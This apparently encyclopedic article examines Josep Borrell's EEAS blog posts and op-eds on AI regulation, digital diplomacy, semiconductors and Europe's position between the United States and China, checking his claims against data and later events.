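# Josep Borrell's EEAS blog posts on technology, artificial intelligence and geopolitics

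## What is Borrell's blog, and which posts deal with technology?

Josep Borrell, a Spanish Socialist politician, was the European Union's foreign policy chief from December 2019 through November 2024. Throughout his term he published blog posts and opinion pieces on the website of the EU's diplomatic service under the title "A Window on the World". Most concern the wars in Ukraine and Gaza, relations with other regions, and the EU's difficulty in acting together. A small part deals with technology: the rules for the internet and artificial intelligence (AI), the supply of semiconductors, the use of new technology in war, and Europe's position between the United States and China. During his term, the United States introduced its first broad controls on exports of advanced chips to China, in October 2022, and the EU wrote the AI Act, which came into force in August 2024.

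Borrell had more technical training than most foreign ministers. He was an aeronautical engineer and economist who had also studied mathematics at Stanford, according to the introduction to *Looking back, looking forward* (2024), the Brussels Institute for Geopolitics' interview with him from his last days in office. He also had some experience of regulating a technical industry, having led the opening of Spain's telecoms market as a minister in the early 1990s, according to the interviewer in EU Cyber Direct's *Navigating the EU's Cyber Diplomacy*.

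### The HR/VP and the unanimity rule

Borrell was both the EU's High Representative for Foreign Affairs and Security Policy and a Vice-President of the European Commission, a joint post known as HR/VP. As High Representative, he worked for the member states, chaired the monthly meetings of EU foreign ministers (the Foreign Affairs Council) and the meetings of defence ministers, and tried to bring both groups to common positions. As Vice-President, he coordinated the external policies of the Commission, the EU's executive, such as trade, development and humanitarian aid. Borrell (2021) wrote in *European Foreign Policy in Times of COVID-19* that the job involves almost as much diplomacy inside the EU as outside it. The HR/VP also heads the European External Action Service (EEAS), the EU's diplomatic service, which is separate from both the Commission and the Council and runs 144 delegations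 around the world.

This double role let Borrell speak about technology but gave him little power over it. The Commission drafts EU law on digital markets and AI, and two of his colleagues were responsible for the main policies: Margrethe Vestager, the executive vice-president for digital policy, and Thierry Breton, the commissioner for the internal market. National governments still control defence, including most military purchases. Borrell could argue for European digital rules abroad and for joint spending on military technology within the EU, but he could not decide either on his own.

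In foreign policy proper he faced a further obstacle. EU governments have kept control of foreign and defence policy, and as a rule the EU can act in these fields only if all 27 agree. Borrell (2024) argues in *Europe Between Two Wars* that majority voting gives a government that fears isolation a reason to look for a compromise, while a government with a veto can hold out alone and ask for something in return for its consent. He saw this happen in December 2023, when EU leaders had to decide on opening membership talks with Ukraine. In *The difficult process of learning to "speak the language of power"*, an essay from the end of his term, Borrell (2024) writes that decisions were delayed by weeks and sometimes months, citing the response to electoral fraud in Belarus in 2020, support for Ukraine, and the Middle East. He doubted that governments would accept ordinary majority voting on such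 matters and suggested a higher threshold, or unanimity minus one or two states.

An official in this position often has no agreed line to present. Borrell told Luuk van Middelaar, who interviewed him for the Brussels Institute for Geopolitics, that he had repeatedly had to answer that there was no European position. When van Middelaar remarked that keeping silent must have been frustrating, Borrell replied that he had "spoken nevertheless". He sometimes did this by changing the label on a statement. A statement by the European Union has the support of every government. When two or three governments disagreed, Borrell issued the text as a statement of the High Representative, and experienced readers understood the difference. A blog post went further, because it did not claim to speak for the governments at all.

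### Whose views are they?

On the blog's front page on the EEAS site, Borrell gives his purpose as "building a European common strategic culture", by which he means roughly that Europeans should come to read the world in the same way. This would make unanimity easier to reach, because governments that see the same dangers are more likely to agree on what to do about them. In a 2021 discussion published by the Egmont Institute as *European Foreign Policy in times of Covid-19*, Borrell blamed the weakness of EU foreign policy partly on the lack of a common understanding of the world. He added that he wrote so much because he enjoyed it, but above all because he believed in narratives. He thought a politician had to be a storyteller, since the framing of an issue often settles who wins the argument.

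This makes the blog a tool of persuasion. Borrell was trying to persuade governments to act, so when a post on chips or AI describes Europe's weakness, it may be partly meant to alarm them.

Borrell also promises "personal views" on the front page. He writes that the duties of the HR/VP "do not always allow me to speak out as clearly ...", and that he will try to do so on the blog. In the opening paragraph, he lists disputes over who sets the rules on technologies among the problems he deals with every day, along with the terms of trade and the effects of climate change.

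The blog is not entirely "personal". In the acknowledgements to *The Year That War Returned to Europe*, a collection of his posts, Borrell (2023) calls the book a collective effort. He thanks colleagues from the EEAS and his private office who helped "by producing ideas and inspiration, by writing and editing", or by commenting on drafts. He used the same formula in the next two volumes. A few names recur, and Guillaume Duval is in all three lists.

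Ministers commonly use speechwriters, and a politician who signs a draft commits himself to it, whoever wrote it. The posts are therefore good evidence of the positions Borrell chose to defend in public, but much weaker evidence of how he would have reasoned or phrased a point alone. A fine distinction between two words in a post on AI may be his, a drafter's, or a compromise between offices.

How far a passage reflects Borrell's own views also depends on how far it departs from agreed policy. In the introduction to his last collection, *Europe in the 'Arc of Fire'*, Borrell (2024) calls for the EU to issue common debt to pay for defence. He knew this was sensitive, having heard the German chancellor refuse several times to pay for arming other countries' armies. His own service tended to be cautious too, and he told van Middelaar that the favourite sentence within the EEAS was "You cannot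 say this". A reader can safely take such a passage as Borrell's own conviction. It is hard to separate his view from the institution's in a post that explains conclusions ministers have just adopted, such as his main text on digital diplomacy, meaning foreign policy about digital technology and its rules.

### The yearly books and the technology texts

The EU's Publications Office collected Borrell's writing in five volumes, one for each year from 2020 to 2024. They mix blog posts with op-eds and speeches, arranged by theme and region. Later readers will probably read the blog in this form, since the EEAS has archived some of the original pages. The last volume came out on 21 November 2024, days before he left office. The books are selections, and the page for the 2021 volume, *Staying on course in troubled waters* (Borrell, 2022), describes it as "not intended to be exhaustive".

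Borrell addressed the posts to people who already followed EU foreign policy, and he often wrote them to explain a meeting or a journey. The EEAS's *Our stakes in digital diplomacy* came out of a Foreign Affairs Council in June 2023, and its *Defence technologies* came out of a conference in Las Palmas in September 2024. His op-eds were for a wider public. *Why Europe's Digital Decade Matters*, which he signed with Vestager, ran in newspapers and on news sites from Brazil to Singapore. Borrell also wrote an op-ed, *The Draghi report and Europe's geopolitical future*, in response to the report on European competitiveness by Mario Draghi, the former president of the European Central Bank.

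Borrell sometimes drew on his speeches for posts. In December 2021 he warned a conference of the European Defence Agency, which he headed, that armies that did not invest in new technology would become irrelevant. *EU armies 'face irrelevance' as they trail Google in tech race* (Stickings, 2021) summarises the speech, and he published a post on the same theme within days.

The table below lists the main technology texts. It covers 2021 less fully, where it is based on individual texts and not on the contents of the yearly volume.

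| Date | Text | Form | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Article with Thierry Breton | Op-ed | Technology, data and information as instruments of political competition |
| July 2020 | *Cyber sanctions: time to act* | Post | The EU's first sanctions against people and organisations behind cyberattacks |
| Early 2021 | *Why Europe's Digital Decade Matters*, with Vestager | Op-ed | A coalition of like-minded countries to set standards for AI and other technologies |
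| December 2021 | *Defence innovation or defence irrelevance is the choice to make* | Post | The case for military research, including on AI |
| 2023 | *Europe's contribution to the UN Global Digital Compact* | Post | The EU's part in a planned United Nations agreement on digital rules |
| Mid-2023 | *Our stakes in digital diplomacy* | Post | Who sets the rules in the digital domain |
| May 2024 | *Three lessons from California* | Post | A visit to the home of the American technology industry |
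| Autumn 2024 | *Defence technologies – time to think big again* | Post | Technological sovereignty in defence |
| Autumn 2024 | *The Draghi report and Europe's geopolitical future* | Op-ed | Europe's lag in innovation and what it means for foreign policy |

Borrell published few texts on technology, nine in five years. The volumes for 2020, 2022, 2023 and 2024 contain 273 titled pieces, excluding introductions, conclusions and annexes, and none has "artificial intelligence" in its title. Judging by their titles, none of the 68 pieces from 2022 is about AI or digital policy, and the closest is one on space and defence. Two of the 80 titles in the 2023 volume are about digital topics. Only one of the 67 titles in the 2024 volume mentions technology, but the California and Draghi texts are also relevant, which makes three.

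A broader definition of technology adds a few more posts. The 2020 volume has a piece on space and another on disinformation. In 2023 Borrell wrote about space and satellites again, and twice about economic security, which means protecting an economy against the use of trade, technology or supply links as weapons. Two titles from 2024 concern foreign interference, in which AI plays a growing part. Even with all of these, the total is only about twenty.

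War accounts for much of the imbalance. The chapter on Russia's invasion contains 25 of the 68 pieces from 2022, and Ukraine and the Middle East together take up 29 of the 80 from 2023. Borrell did address digital questions in 2022, although the book has no title on them for that year. After EU ministers adopted conclusions on digital diplomacy that July, he told reporters that digital issues were no longer a subject for engineers but "a battleground of technologies, values and narrative", according to Agence Europe's *EU Council agrees on more concerted European approach*.

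Titles are also a crude measure because Borrell often mentioned AI in texts about other subjects, usually as one item in a list. In the 2021 discussion at the Egmont Institute, he listed it with 5G networks and rare earths as a field of strategic investment in which Europe must not depend on others. Later in the same talk, he listed it with cyber as a problem for which no multilateral system of rules existed. In the introduction to the 2024 volume, he named AI and drones as areas in which Europe's defence industry was not good enough. He did not explain what the technology does in any of these passages.

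## Why did he treat the rules for AI as a foreign-policy question?

Even before ChatGPT existed, Borrell believed that whoever sets the rules for a technology gains power over the countries that use it. In *Munich Security Conference, 20 February 2022*, his opening statement to a panel with the French and German defence ministers, Borrell (2022) said, "Who sets the rules, will rule the world". He was talking about standards for data and surveillance software, which governments negotiate in United Nations (UN) bodies and elsewhere.

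EU governments adopted conclusions on digital diplomacy in July 2022, but named no specific technology outside two paragraphs on data, according to Digital Watch's *EU Council Conclusions on digital diplomacy* (2022). OpenAI released ChatGPT that November. On 26 June 2023, the Foreign Affairs Council adopted a second set of conclusions, in which ministers singled out AI as a field that needed a human-centric approach, according to Agence Europe's *Digital diplomacy, EU countries determined to advance a human-centric approach to technology*. The EU uses that term for technology policy that puts individual rights ahead of state control or company interests. On 27 June, the EEAS published Borrell's explanation, *Our stakes in digital diplomacy*.

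Borrell took his premise from his post of 7 May 2023, which compared two forecasts. In one, the United States and China lead rival blocs with separate security arrangements, computer systems and payment networks. In the other, many states assert themselves and deal with whoever suits them. Borrell thought the number of great powers mattered less than whether agreed rules would bind large and small states alike. In June he added that this applied most in the digital world, and gave three reasons: some governments want to take control of the internet, AI needs rules that everyone accepts, and Europe can set rules only if it also leads in technology.

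Borrell's point about leadership means that Europe can influence the rules only if it leads in technology. This is in tension with his premise of a rules-based world, because if only technology leaders write the rules, such a world also depends on power.

### Who should run the internet?

No single government or treaty organisation runs the internet. ICANN, a non-profit organisation in California, coordinates domain names, and engineers agree on protocols in open working groups. Governments, companies and civil society groups also take part. Borrell credits this multi-stakeholder model with the internet's success. He writes that some states want to replace it with "might is right" and decide alone what happens online.

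His evidence is the joint declaration that Russia and China issued on 4 February 2022, in which they claimed a "sovereign right to regulate national segments of the Internet". Borrell dates it to "just a few days" before the invasion of Ukraine, though the gap was nearly three weeks. He also quotes only part of the sentence. In the fuller version from TASS, the Russian state news agency, the two governments also call for equal rights in running the internet and a larger role for the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency in which governments hold the votes. Those proposals could appeal to countries that see the present arrangement as American, whatever they think of censorship.

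The EU also regulates the internet on its own territory, more than most, so Borrell cannot object to states making rules as such. His objection has to be about what the rules are for. He came closest to saying so three months earlier, in the EEAS's *Europe's contribution to the UN Global Digital Compact*, where he describes three competing models. Some countries put the state's ability to control its citizens at the centre, others let private companies gather too much power, and the EU puts individuals first. By June he was comparing only two models, an open one and a state-controlled one. He left the model of overly powerful companies out of the comparison and mentioned Silicon Valley instead as a place where people were waiting for the EU's AI law.

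Borrell first wrote about the Russian-Chinese declaration on 23 February 2022, the day before Russia invaded Ukraine. He called it a "revisionist manifesto" and focused on its vocabulary. Russia and China speak of "genuine democracy", which they say each country should practise according to its national conditions. Two months earlier, when President Biden held his Summit for Democracy, China had argued in a white paper that a democracy should be judged by whether it produces results. Borrell saw a practical danger that diplomats would accept an innocent-sounding phrase to get a resolution through, and that other governments would later interpret it in a harmful way. He summed this up as "the technical and the legal is the political".

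The version of that post in his yearly volume omits the Munich passage on technology standards, but the reasoning still applies. A definition that specialists agree on in a standards body can determine what a surveillance system is allowed to do. Borrell also thought the real audience for the declaration was governments and publics in Africa, South-East Asia, Latin America and the Middle East. He called these countries "swing states" because they had not settled on either model.

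If those countries divide, the result is what Borrell calls a "splinternet", an internet broken into parts with different rules and, eventually, different technical standards. He returned to this in September 2023 in *Multipolarity without multilateralism*, writing that Russia and China could impose their own standards and force third countries to align with one system or the other. He expected large economic costs and less cooperation on problems such as climate change.

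### What did he say about ChatGPT and "existential risks"?

In a short passage on AI in *Our stakes in digital diplomacy*, Borrell writes that "Chat-GPT and other similar models" had brought AI to public attention and that their potential to boost innovation is "enormous". He also mentions "well-founded data and privacy protection concerns", which had led some governments and businesses to ban their staff from using the tools. He adds that "some authoritative voices from inside the tech industry" were warning of "existential risks" and of people being "harmed or killed" by AI.

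He does not discuss how likely the harm in the warning is, how it would come about or what might prevent it. His next sentence is "Obviously, Artificial Intelligence has enormous strategic and security implications", and the next paragraph is about the AI Act. He calls the privacy concerns well-founded, whereas on existential risk he vouches only for the standing of the people who raised it. A drafter may have chosen that wording, but nothing later in the post corrects the impression it gives.

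In the 2023 volume, Borrell supports the sentence about "voices" with a single footnote, to a *Forbes* article about one man, the former Google head Eric Schmidt, who had spoken at a *Wall Street Journal* event that May. According to the Washington Examiner's *Artificial intelligence poses 'existential risk' and could kill many people*, Schmidt defined an existential risk as "many, many, many, many people harmed or killed" and had in mind systems that would exist "not today, but reasonably soon". He gave examples, including AI that finds unknown flaws in software. Borrell kept the alarming words but left out the examples, which a foreign ministry could have used. He also left out academics such as the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who were among the hundreds of researchers and company heads who signed a public statement a week after Schmidt spoke. The statement compared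 the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war.

The AI Act was an odd answer to such a warning. The Commission drafted it in 2021, before ChatGPT, mainly to regulate particular uses of AI such as hiring and credit scoring. Legislators added duties for the most powerful general-purpose models during the negotiations. The Act also exempts military and national security uses, so it leaves out much of what Borrell meant by "strategic and security implications". He turned to the Act after describing the danger because he was writing about who makes the rules for AI, and the Act contained the EU's rules.

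In a similar post on the UN's Global Digital Compact, Borrell calls the abilities of AI "truly astonishing" and writes that "we say yes to the development of AI", provided that human identity and dignity stay at the centre. He is fairly specific about the internet, where he wants no shutdowns, protection for personal data, and the same rights online as offline, but for AI he only hopes that the compact will give "essential guidance".

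### Could everyone agree on the rules?

In June 2023 Borrell wanted rules for AI "accepted and supported by all", but by September he was less hopeful. After that year's UN General Assembly, he wrote that large conferences where every country decides together were working "less and less" because the United States and China did not agree on what international order they wanted. He suggested "minilateralism" instead, meaning agreements on single issues among like-minded states, and thought it could suit AI, where international regulation was still weak. He thought the group would have to bring in important countries of the South and grow gradually to avoid a confrontation between blocs.

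He was somewhat too pessimistic about the UN itself. Its members adopted the non-binding Global Digital Compact by consensus in September 2024. In June 2026 the Commission reported in *An International Digital Strategy for the European Union* (2026), a note circulated by the Council of the European Union, that governments had since given the Internet Governance Forum, a UN meeting place built on the multi-stakeholder model, a permanent mandate, and that the UN had started a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Neither body can compel a government or a company to do anything, but it was still possible to seek worldwide agreement through the UN.

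In 2023 Borrell also saw a hopeful sign in the American decision to rejoin UNESCO, the UN's education and science agency, which had become active on AI ethics. But in July 2025 the Trump administration announced that the United States would leave again at the end of 2026.

### Cables, data centres and the "battle of offers"

Borrell did not expect arguments about rights to win over the undecided countries. In May 2023 he wrote that there was a global battle of narratives "and, even more, a battle of offers". A government that needs broadband will compare what Europe, China and others offer to build and at what price. The choice has political effects because a network's supplier often also provides its maintenance, security and technical standards. The European Council on Foreign Relations (ECFR), a think tank, describes in *The geopolitics of technology* how China used attractively priced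 5G equipment to gain control of telecom networks abroad, while trying to impose its technical standards through international organisations.

The EU's counter-offer is Global Gateway, a programme of infrastructure investment abroad that it launched in 2021. Borrell listed submarine and overland fibre-optic cables, data centres and a digital alliance with Latin America and the Caribbean. One cable links Europe with Latin America, and another, called Medusa, crosses the Mediterranean. He also promised Africa what he called a fair model for data, in which Europe would help local companies use the data rather than simply "grab the data produced in Africa" and earn money from it at home.

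In the post, he also argues that Europe had the industry to back its rules. He points out that two of the world's five fastest supercomputers were in Finland and Italy, which was correct in June 2023, although the Italian machine had dropped to sixth by November. European firms also produced much of what he calls the "plumbing" of the digital world, such as undersea cables and 5G equipment. These are real strengths, but none of his examples is a company that builds AI models, and the uses he names for the supercomputers are climate research and pandemics. His evidence supports a European role in connecting countries to the internet much better than a European lead in AI.

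Funding was the other weak point. In his op-ed on the Draghi report in late 2024, Borrell conceded that the additional money Europe could realistically raise for Global Gateway "remains very limited", while China had provided "massive financial support" for infrastructure in Africa and Latin America. The programme has nevertheless grown since. The Commission's 2026 note lists an 11,700-kilometre cable system from Italy to India, support for 90,000 kilometres of fibre in Nigeria, and a network that joins seven European supercomputing centres with seven in Latin America and the Caribbean. This is the Commission's account of its own work, and it describes several of these projects as plans or contributions to plans.

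### Does EU regulation win followers?

Borrell's confidence in the AI Act depended on the Brussels effect, the legal scholar Anu Bradford's term for the spread of EU rules beyond the EU. Rules can spread because a company that must follow them to sell in Europe finds it cheaper to apply them everywhere, or because legislators elsewhere copy them. In June 2023 Borrell wrote that people used to dismiss EU rules on AI as the work of "a bunch of bureaucrats intent on killing innovation", but that many, "also in Silicon Valley", were now awaiting the Act. Three days later more than 150 executives, from companies including Airbus and Renault, published an open letter warning that the draft would damage Europe's competitiveness.

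A year later, Borrell reported first-hand evidence in the EEAS's *Three lessons from California*. His second lesson was that lawmakers and technology executives there broadly welcomed EU regulation. Legislators in Sacramento, the state capital, were "keen to align California's legislation with the EU AI Act" and wanted American users to have the same data protection and privacy as Europeans. Other American states often follow California, so Borrell called Sacramento the place where the Brussels effect meets the "California effect". He added that the executives knew AI could be dangerous and accepted the need for guardrails.

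The evidence is thin. The only two people from the industry Borrell names are Jensen Huang, the head of the chip designer NVIDIA, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic. He reports Huang's advice that every country should invest in AI and Clark's praise for European scientists, but attributes no opinion on the AI Act to either. Executives who meet the EU's foreign policy chief also have reason to be polite about EU laws. They may welcome the idea of regulation while opposing most of the details.

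California adopted only part of the European approach. In September 2024, four months after the visit, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, the legislature's main bill on the safety of large AI models. A year later he signed a less demanding bill, SB 53, which requires developers of the most powerful models to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. These duties resemble the EU's for the same class of model. Neither bill reproduced the rest of the AI Act, which sorts uses of AI by risk and bans some of them. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the EU's rules for high-risk uses from August 2026 to as late as December 2027, partly because the technical standards companies need to comply were not ready. Borrell was right that the Act would influence legislators abroad, but he overestimated how much of it they would want and how firmly the EU would keep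 to it.

Borrell had become more critical of European regulation by the time he left office. In the Draghi op-ed, he recalls that a report had already called for simpler European rules in 2010 and finds that nothing had improved. He then quotes Draghi presenting the new report: "For the most part, we have done all we can to limit innovation". Borrell does not dispute this and goes on to call for urgent action. In 2023, he had been glad that people no longer made this kind of charge against the AI Act.

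Draghi's report includes the AI Act among the burdens on European technology firms. Borrell does not mention the Act at that point in the op-ed, but the conflict is hard to resolve by saying that Draghi was talking about red tape in general.

Borrell seems to have treated the rules for AI as a foreign-policy question because he thought regulation always reflects the balance of power. He wrote this in September 2023, adding that Europeans were "more willing to regulate AI than capable of developing a European AI ecosystem". He had been making the point less bluntly since the Munich speech, when he warned admirers of the Brussels effect that Europe would not lead in setting technology standards tomorrow "if we are not a leader on developing technology today". On this view the EU's influence over rules is real, but it comes from the size of its market and the strength of its industry, and will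 fade if the industry falls behind. Borrell could therefore enjoy the welcome in Sacramento and still agree with Draghi that Europe was in trouble.

This makes his position consistent, but it leaves out Draghi's worry that the rules themselves may hold back the companies Europe needs. Borrell wrote in 2023 that the EU would pursue "both innovation and regulation", as if there were no trade-off between them. He did see that exporting rules could damage diplomatic relations. In the same op-ed, he admitted that the EU's law against imports linked to deforestation had caused serious difficulties with Brazil, Indonesia and West African countries. He asked that the EU discuss such measures with its partners beforehand, but he did not apply that lesson to AI.

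### The 2025 International Digital Strategy

EU leaders asked for a strategy on global digital affairs in April 2024, while Borrell was in office, according to the EEAS's *Digital Diplomacy for a secure and competitive Europe* (2025). His successor, Kaja Kallas, and the Commission produced it in June 2025. *An International Digital Strategy for the European Union* (European Commission, 2025) lists three objectives in this order: to make European technology more competitive, to make the EU and its partners more secure, and to shape global digital rules. It offers partner countries help with "AI Factories", which give companies and researchers access to supercomputers. Its "Tech Business Offer" packages European connectivity, software and training for foreign governments, which seems consistent with Borrell's idea of a battle of offers.

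Some analysts saw the strategy as a change of direction. Diplo, a foundation that trains diplomats in digital policy, published an analysis by Jovan Kurbalija that described a move away from the values of the 2023 conclusions towards security and competition, with less prominence for the Brussels effect. *Europe's new digital diplomacy*, Digital Watch's summary of that analysis, said the EU was playing down the AI Act and giving human rights a supporting role, so the two sources are close to one opinion. SwissCore's *Europe's expanding ambitions for digital diplomacy*, by contrast, presents the strategy as building on the 2023 conclusions.

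The order of the objectives supports Kurbalija, although the Commission still promises to promote the EU's regulatory approach abroad and to keep digital policy human-centric. The change from Borrell's post is smaller. He had already asked for investment, cables, trusted suppliers and attention to economic security. He had also ended his argument by warning that rules without industry would not last, and the Commission begins with that warning.

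His premise came under more pressure. In March 2026 Commission President Ursula von der Leyen warned that Europe could no longer rely solely on the old world order. Borrell, by then out of office, replied that its "expiration cannot be decreed by anyone in a speech", as Yeni Şafak reported in *Borrell rejects claims rules-based order has 'expired,' defends international law* (2026).

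## What did he say about chips, investment and the rivalry between the United States and China?

As early as September 2020, Borrell advised the EU in an article for the Spanish journal *Política Exterior* to "look at the world from its own point of view" so as not to become trapped between the United States and China. This approach became known as the "Sinatra doctrine", after the song "My Way", though it did not mean equal distance from both. Discussing the article for the French think tank Institut Montaigne, Godement and Duclos (2020) noted that he rejected a new Cold War, and concluded that Europeans were still "closer to Washington than to Beijing".

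This aim is usually called strategic autonomy, the capacity to act on one's own interests without needing another power's permission or supplies. The term came from defence debates, and Borrell extended it to trade, finance and investment in a December 2020 post. In a Japan Times op-ed a month later, *Europe watershed year* (2021), he justified this by arguing that trade, technology, investment and even tourism had once brought countries closer together but had become "instruments of power".

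Borrell used the term "weaponisation of interdependence" for a country's threat to withhold something its customers cannot quickly buy elsewhere. His standard example was Russian gas. In *Speech by High Representative/Vice-President Josep Borrell at the Hoover Institution*, Borrell (2024) said that Russia's share of Europe's gas had fallen from 40% to 9% in about two years. The 9% figure is roughly right for pipeline gas alone. Russia still supplied about 15% in 2023 when liquefied gas, which arrives by ship, is included.

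In the same speech he said the United States had kept its quarter of the world economy for thirty years while Europe's share had shrunk. Europe therefore risked becoming "collateral damage" in the contest between the United States and China, which he expected to shape international relations for decades.

### De-risking and its own risks

Borrell was due to speak in Beijing in April 2023, but he caught COVID-19 and published the speech as an EEAS post, *My view on China and EU-China relations*. He names cobalt, manganese and magnesium as materials for which Europe relies too much on a few countries, including China. He adds that the real dependence is on manufactured imports that contain such materials, so where a material is refined matters as well as where it is mined.

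In June 2023 Borrell said that Europe imported 98% of its rare earths from China, according to Geopolitique.eu's *We must learn to live with China* (2023). But Eurostat's trade data for 2022 put China's share of rare earth imports at about 40% by weight. Europe depends almost entirely on China for the permanent magnets made from rare earths, which are used in electric motors and wind turbines. In April 2025 China began to require export licences for several rare earths and for magnets, and some European car-parts factories had to stop work within weeks.

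Borrell proposed diversifying suppliers, screening investments and controlling exports. Von der Leyen called this "de-risking", and Borrell said that this and "strategic autonomy" amounted to the same thing. But European leaders used "de-risking" about China, while strategic autonomy applies to any supplier, including the United States.

In *Speech by High Representative/Vice-President Josep Borrell on EU-China relations*, Borrell (2023) warned the European Parliament that de-risking could fail. If Europe bought more from other Asian countries, he said, those countries would import more from China to make the goods. Europe would still depend on China, but through an intermediary that Beijing could pressure more easily. He thought the greatest geopolitical danger was that de-risking would tighten China's hold on the whole Asian economy. He also rejected decoupling, arguing that Europe depended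 on international trade more than twice as much as the United States did.

Some of his statements on trade were less careful. He told Parliament that the EU's trade deficit with China, about €400 billion in 2022, "continues growing". The deficit fell to about €290 billion in 2023.

That June, Borrell and the Commission presented a joint plan on economic security. In EEAS's *Economic security*, he writes that the rivalry between the United States and China was "to a large extent" the reason for it. The plan covers four risks: broken supply chains, attacks on critical infrastructure, leaks of sensitive technology, and economic coercion. He hoped that Europe could guard against them without helping to divide the world into two blocs. He had made the same point in a private letter to ministers in May, quoted in The National's *EU must not get caught up in China-US rivalry, says Borrell* (2023),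 in which he urged them not to accept the idea of a "zero-sum game" with only one winner.

The plan could do little by itself, because national governments hold many of the instruments, including export licences. They could not agree whether to control European investment in foreign technology firms, which Borrell called "uncharted territory". He was still complaining about this division of powers in late 2024, when he pointed out in his op-ed on the Draghi report that under the Lisbon Treaty the HR/VP was also supposed to chair trade ministers' meetings, a provision the EU had not applied for years.

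### Taiwan and the American chip controls

The most advanced chips, including those that train AI models, come mainly from factories in Taiwan, which China claims as its territory. In an op-ed in the French weekly *Le Journal du Dimanche* on 23 April 2023, Borrell called on European navies to patrol the Taiwan Strait. He wrote that Taiwan concerns Europe "economically, commercially and technologically", but did not mention chips. The 2023 volume of his writings reprints the op-ed as "A cold look at China".

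He made his remark about chips in the speech to Parliament five days earlier, saying that a takeover by force would be unacceptable economically as well as in principle, given Taiwan's role in making the world's most advanced semiconductors. DW's *Top EU diplomat calls for navy patrols in Taiwan Strait* (2023) quotes both texts side by side, which makes them easy to confuse. He did not explain in either text what Europe would do if the supply stopped.

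The EU's main response was the Chips Act of 2023, which aimed to raise Europe's share of world chip production to 20% by 2030. In April 2025 the European Court of Auditors judged that the EU was very unlikely to meet that target, citing a Commission forecast of 11.7%.

Borrell had also distanced himself from American policy on chips. The American export controls of October 2022 covered advanced chips and the equipment for making them, and also applied to non-American companies. According to the Martens Centre's *Where the US-China microchip leave the EU* (2022), the controls were meant to deny China the technology behind new AI systems, quantum computers and military equipment. In a debate in the European Parliament on 22 November, Borrell called the United States Europe's most important ally but said that "in some cases" the EU would not take the same approach to China. Bermingham reported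 in *EU will not follow US’ China policy, top diplomat says* that several members thought him too soft. Dutch officials were also resisting American pressure at the time, because the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the circuits on advanced chips.

That resistance soon weakened. In 2023 the Dutch government, which had kept ASML's most advanced machines out of China since 2019, began to require licences to export some of the company's older ones. A single government thus made the decision that mattered most for Europe's position on chips, and it moved closer to Washington's position.

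In 2025 a dispute unrelated to Taiwan threatened European factories with a chip shortage. It centred on Nexperia, a Chinese-owned company in the Netherlands that makes cheap, simple chips for cars. At the end of September, the United States extended its export restrictions to subsidiaries of blacklisted Chinese firms, which would have included Nexperia. A day later the Dutch government took control of major decisions at the company. China then blocked exports from the Chinese plant where Nexperia finishes most of its chips, and European carmakers warned that production lines would soon stop. The dispute is a good example of the collateral damage Borrell had in mind, although he and most other politicians had been focused on advanced chips.

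*Tech War 2.0* (2025), a brief from the EU's security think tank, EUISS, recommends "buy European and partner" rules for vital sectors and pooling economic strength to deter China. It also advises Europe to make sure that Washington does not sacrifice European technology interests in its dealings with Beijing.

### What he took from California

The first of Borrell's three lessons from his visit to California in May 2024 was that Europe was deeply involved in the AI boom but had to invest far more to keep its innovations at home.

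To show that Europe was involved, Borrell described the chain of companies behind an AI chip. NVIDIA, in California, designs the chips. It relies on manufacturers in Asia, which cannot make the most advanced chips without ASML's machines, and ASML buys parts from thousands of smaller European firms. Europe has leverage because only ASML makes these machines. But most of the profit from AI chips goes to the designer, and Europe had no designer of NVIDIA's size.

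Jensen Huang of NVIDIA told Borrell that every country should invest in AI because "No one can afford to outsource this technology". Borrell relayed this as a simple message, without mentioning that Huang was selling the chips those countries would need to buy. A government that follows the advice may own its data centre and still depend on an American supplier for the chips it runs on.

Borrell blamed several things for the lack of European technology giants. He thought attitudes to risk and the number of languages were hard to change, but the shortage of money was not. To show the shortage, he cited figures for private investment in AI in 2023. The United States attracted €62.5 billion, about seven times as much as the EU and the United Kingdom together (around €9 billion), and China attracted €7.3 billion.

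Borrell's source was Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2024*, an annual survey from the university's institute for human-centred AI. The report put AI investment in the United States at $67.2 billion, nearly 8.7 times the Chinese total. Borrell's figures for the two countries are close to these after conversion to euros. He did not mention that investment had risen by 22.1% in the United States since 2022 and fallen by 14.1% in the EU and the United Kingdom, which would have strengthened his case.

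The gap has since grown much wider. The table compares his figures with those for 2025 from Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). The amounts are in different currencies, and the later figure for Europe may cover more countries, so the ratios are a better comparison.

| | Private AI investment, 2023 (Borrell) | US total as a multiple | Private AI investment, 2025 (Stanford HAI) | US total as a multiple |
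|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | €62.5 billion | – | $285.9 billion | – |
| Europe | about €9 billion | 6.9 | $20.9 billion | 13.7 |
| China | €7.3 billion | 8.6 | $12.4 billion | 23.0 |

The United Kingdom, which is outside the EU, accounts for $5.9 billion of the European total. Without it, the American lead over the rest of Europe is about 19 to 1. A few very large deals explain much of the difference. OpenAI raised $40 billion in one round in 2025, nearly twice what all European AI companies raised that year.

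Borrell wrote that venture capitalists were turning to Europe because China had become effectively closed to American investors. Between 2024 and 2025, however, private AI investment grew by 160.2% in the United States and by only 7.2% in Europe.

Private investment is also an imperfect measure of who is ahead. Borrell's figures put Europe narrowly ahead of China, but they leave out Chinese state funds, which invested an estimated $184 billion in AI companies between 2000 and 2023. China has also done far more with its money than its investment ratio with the United States would suggest. In March 2026 the best American model led the best Chinese one by just 2.7 percentage points, according to Quartz, and Chinese developers released 30 notable models in 2025, against 50 from the United States. Europe's known public spending on AI is much smaller than China's. Stanford HAI found about $3.7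 billion in European public contracts for AI from 2013 to 2024, including $1.6 billion from the United Kingdom but excluding grants.

### Computers and savings

Borrell wanted public money to go above all into supercomputers and quantum technology, because large AI models need vast computing capacity that young companies cannot afford. He also wanted the next Commission to build a Savings and Investments Union, an idea he took from a report by the former Italian prime minister Enrico Letta.

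Borrell cites a figure of about €33 trillion for Europeans' private savings. Much of this is in bank deposits, and banks are reluctant to lend to a start-up with no property to offer as security. Investors who might take the risk face different tax, insolvency and supervision rules in each country. A single capital market would make it easier for a pension fund in one member state to back a company in another. Borrell told his Stanford audience that without one, European savings would rush to the larger American market.

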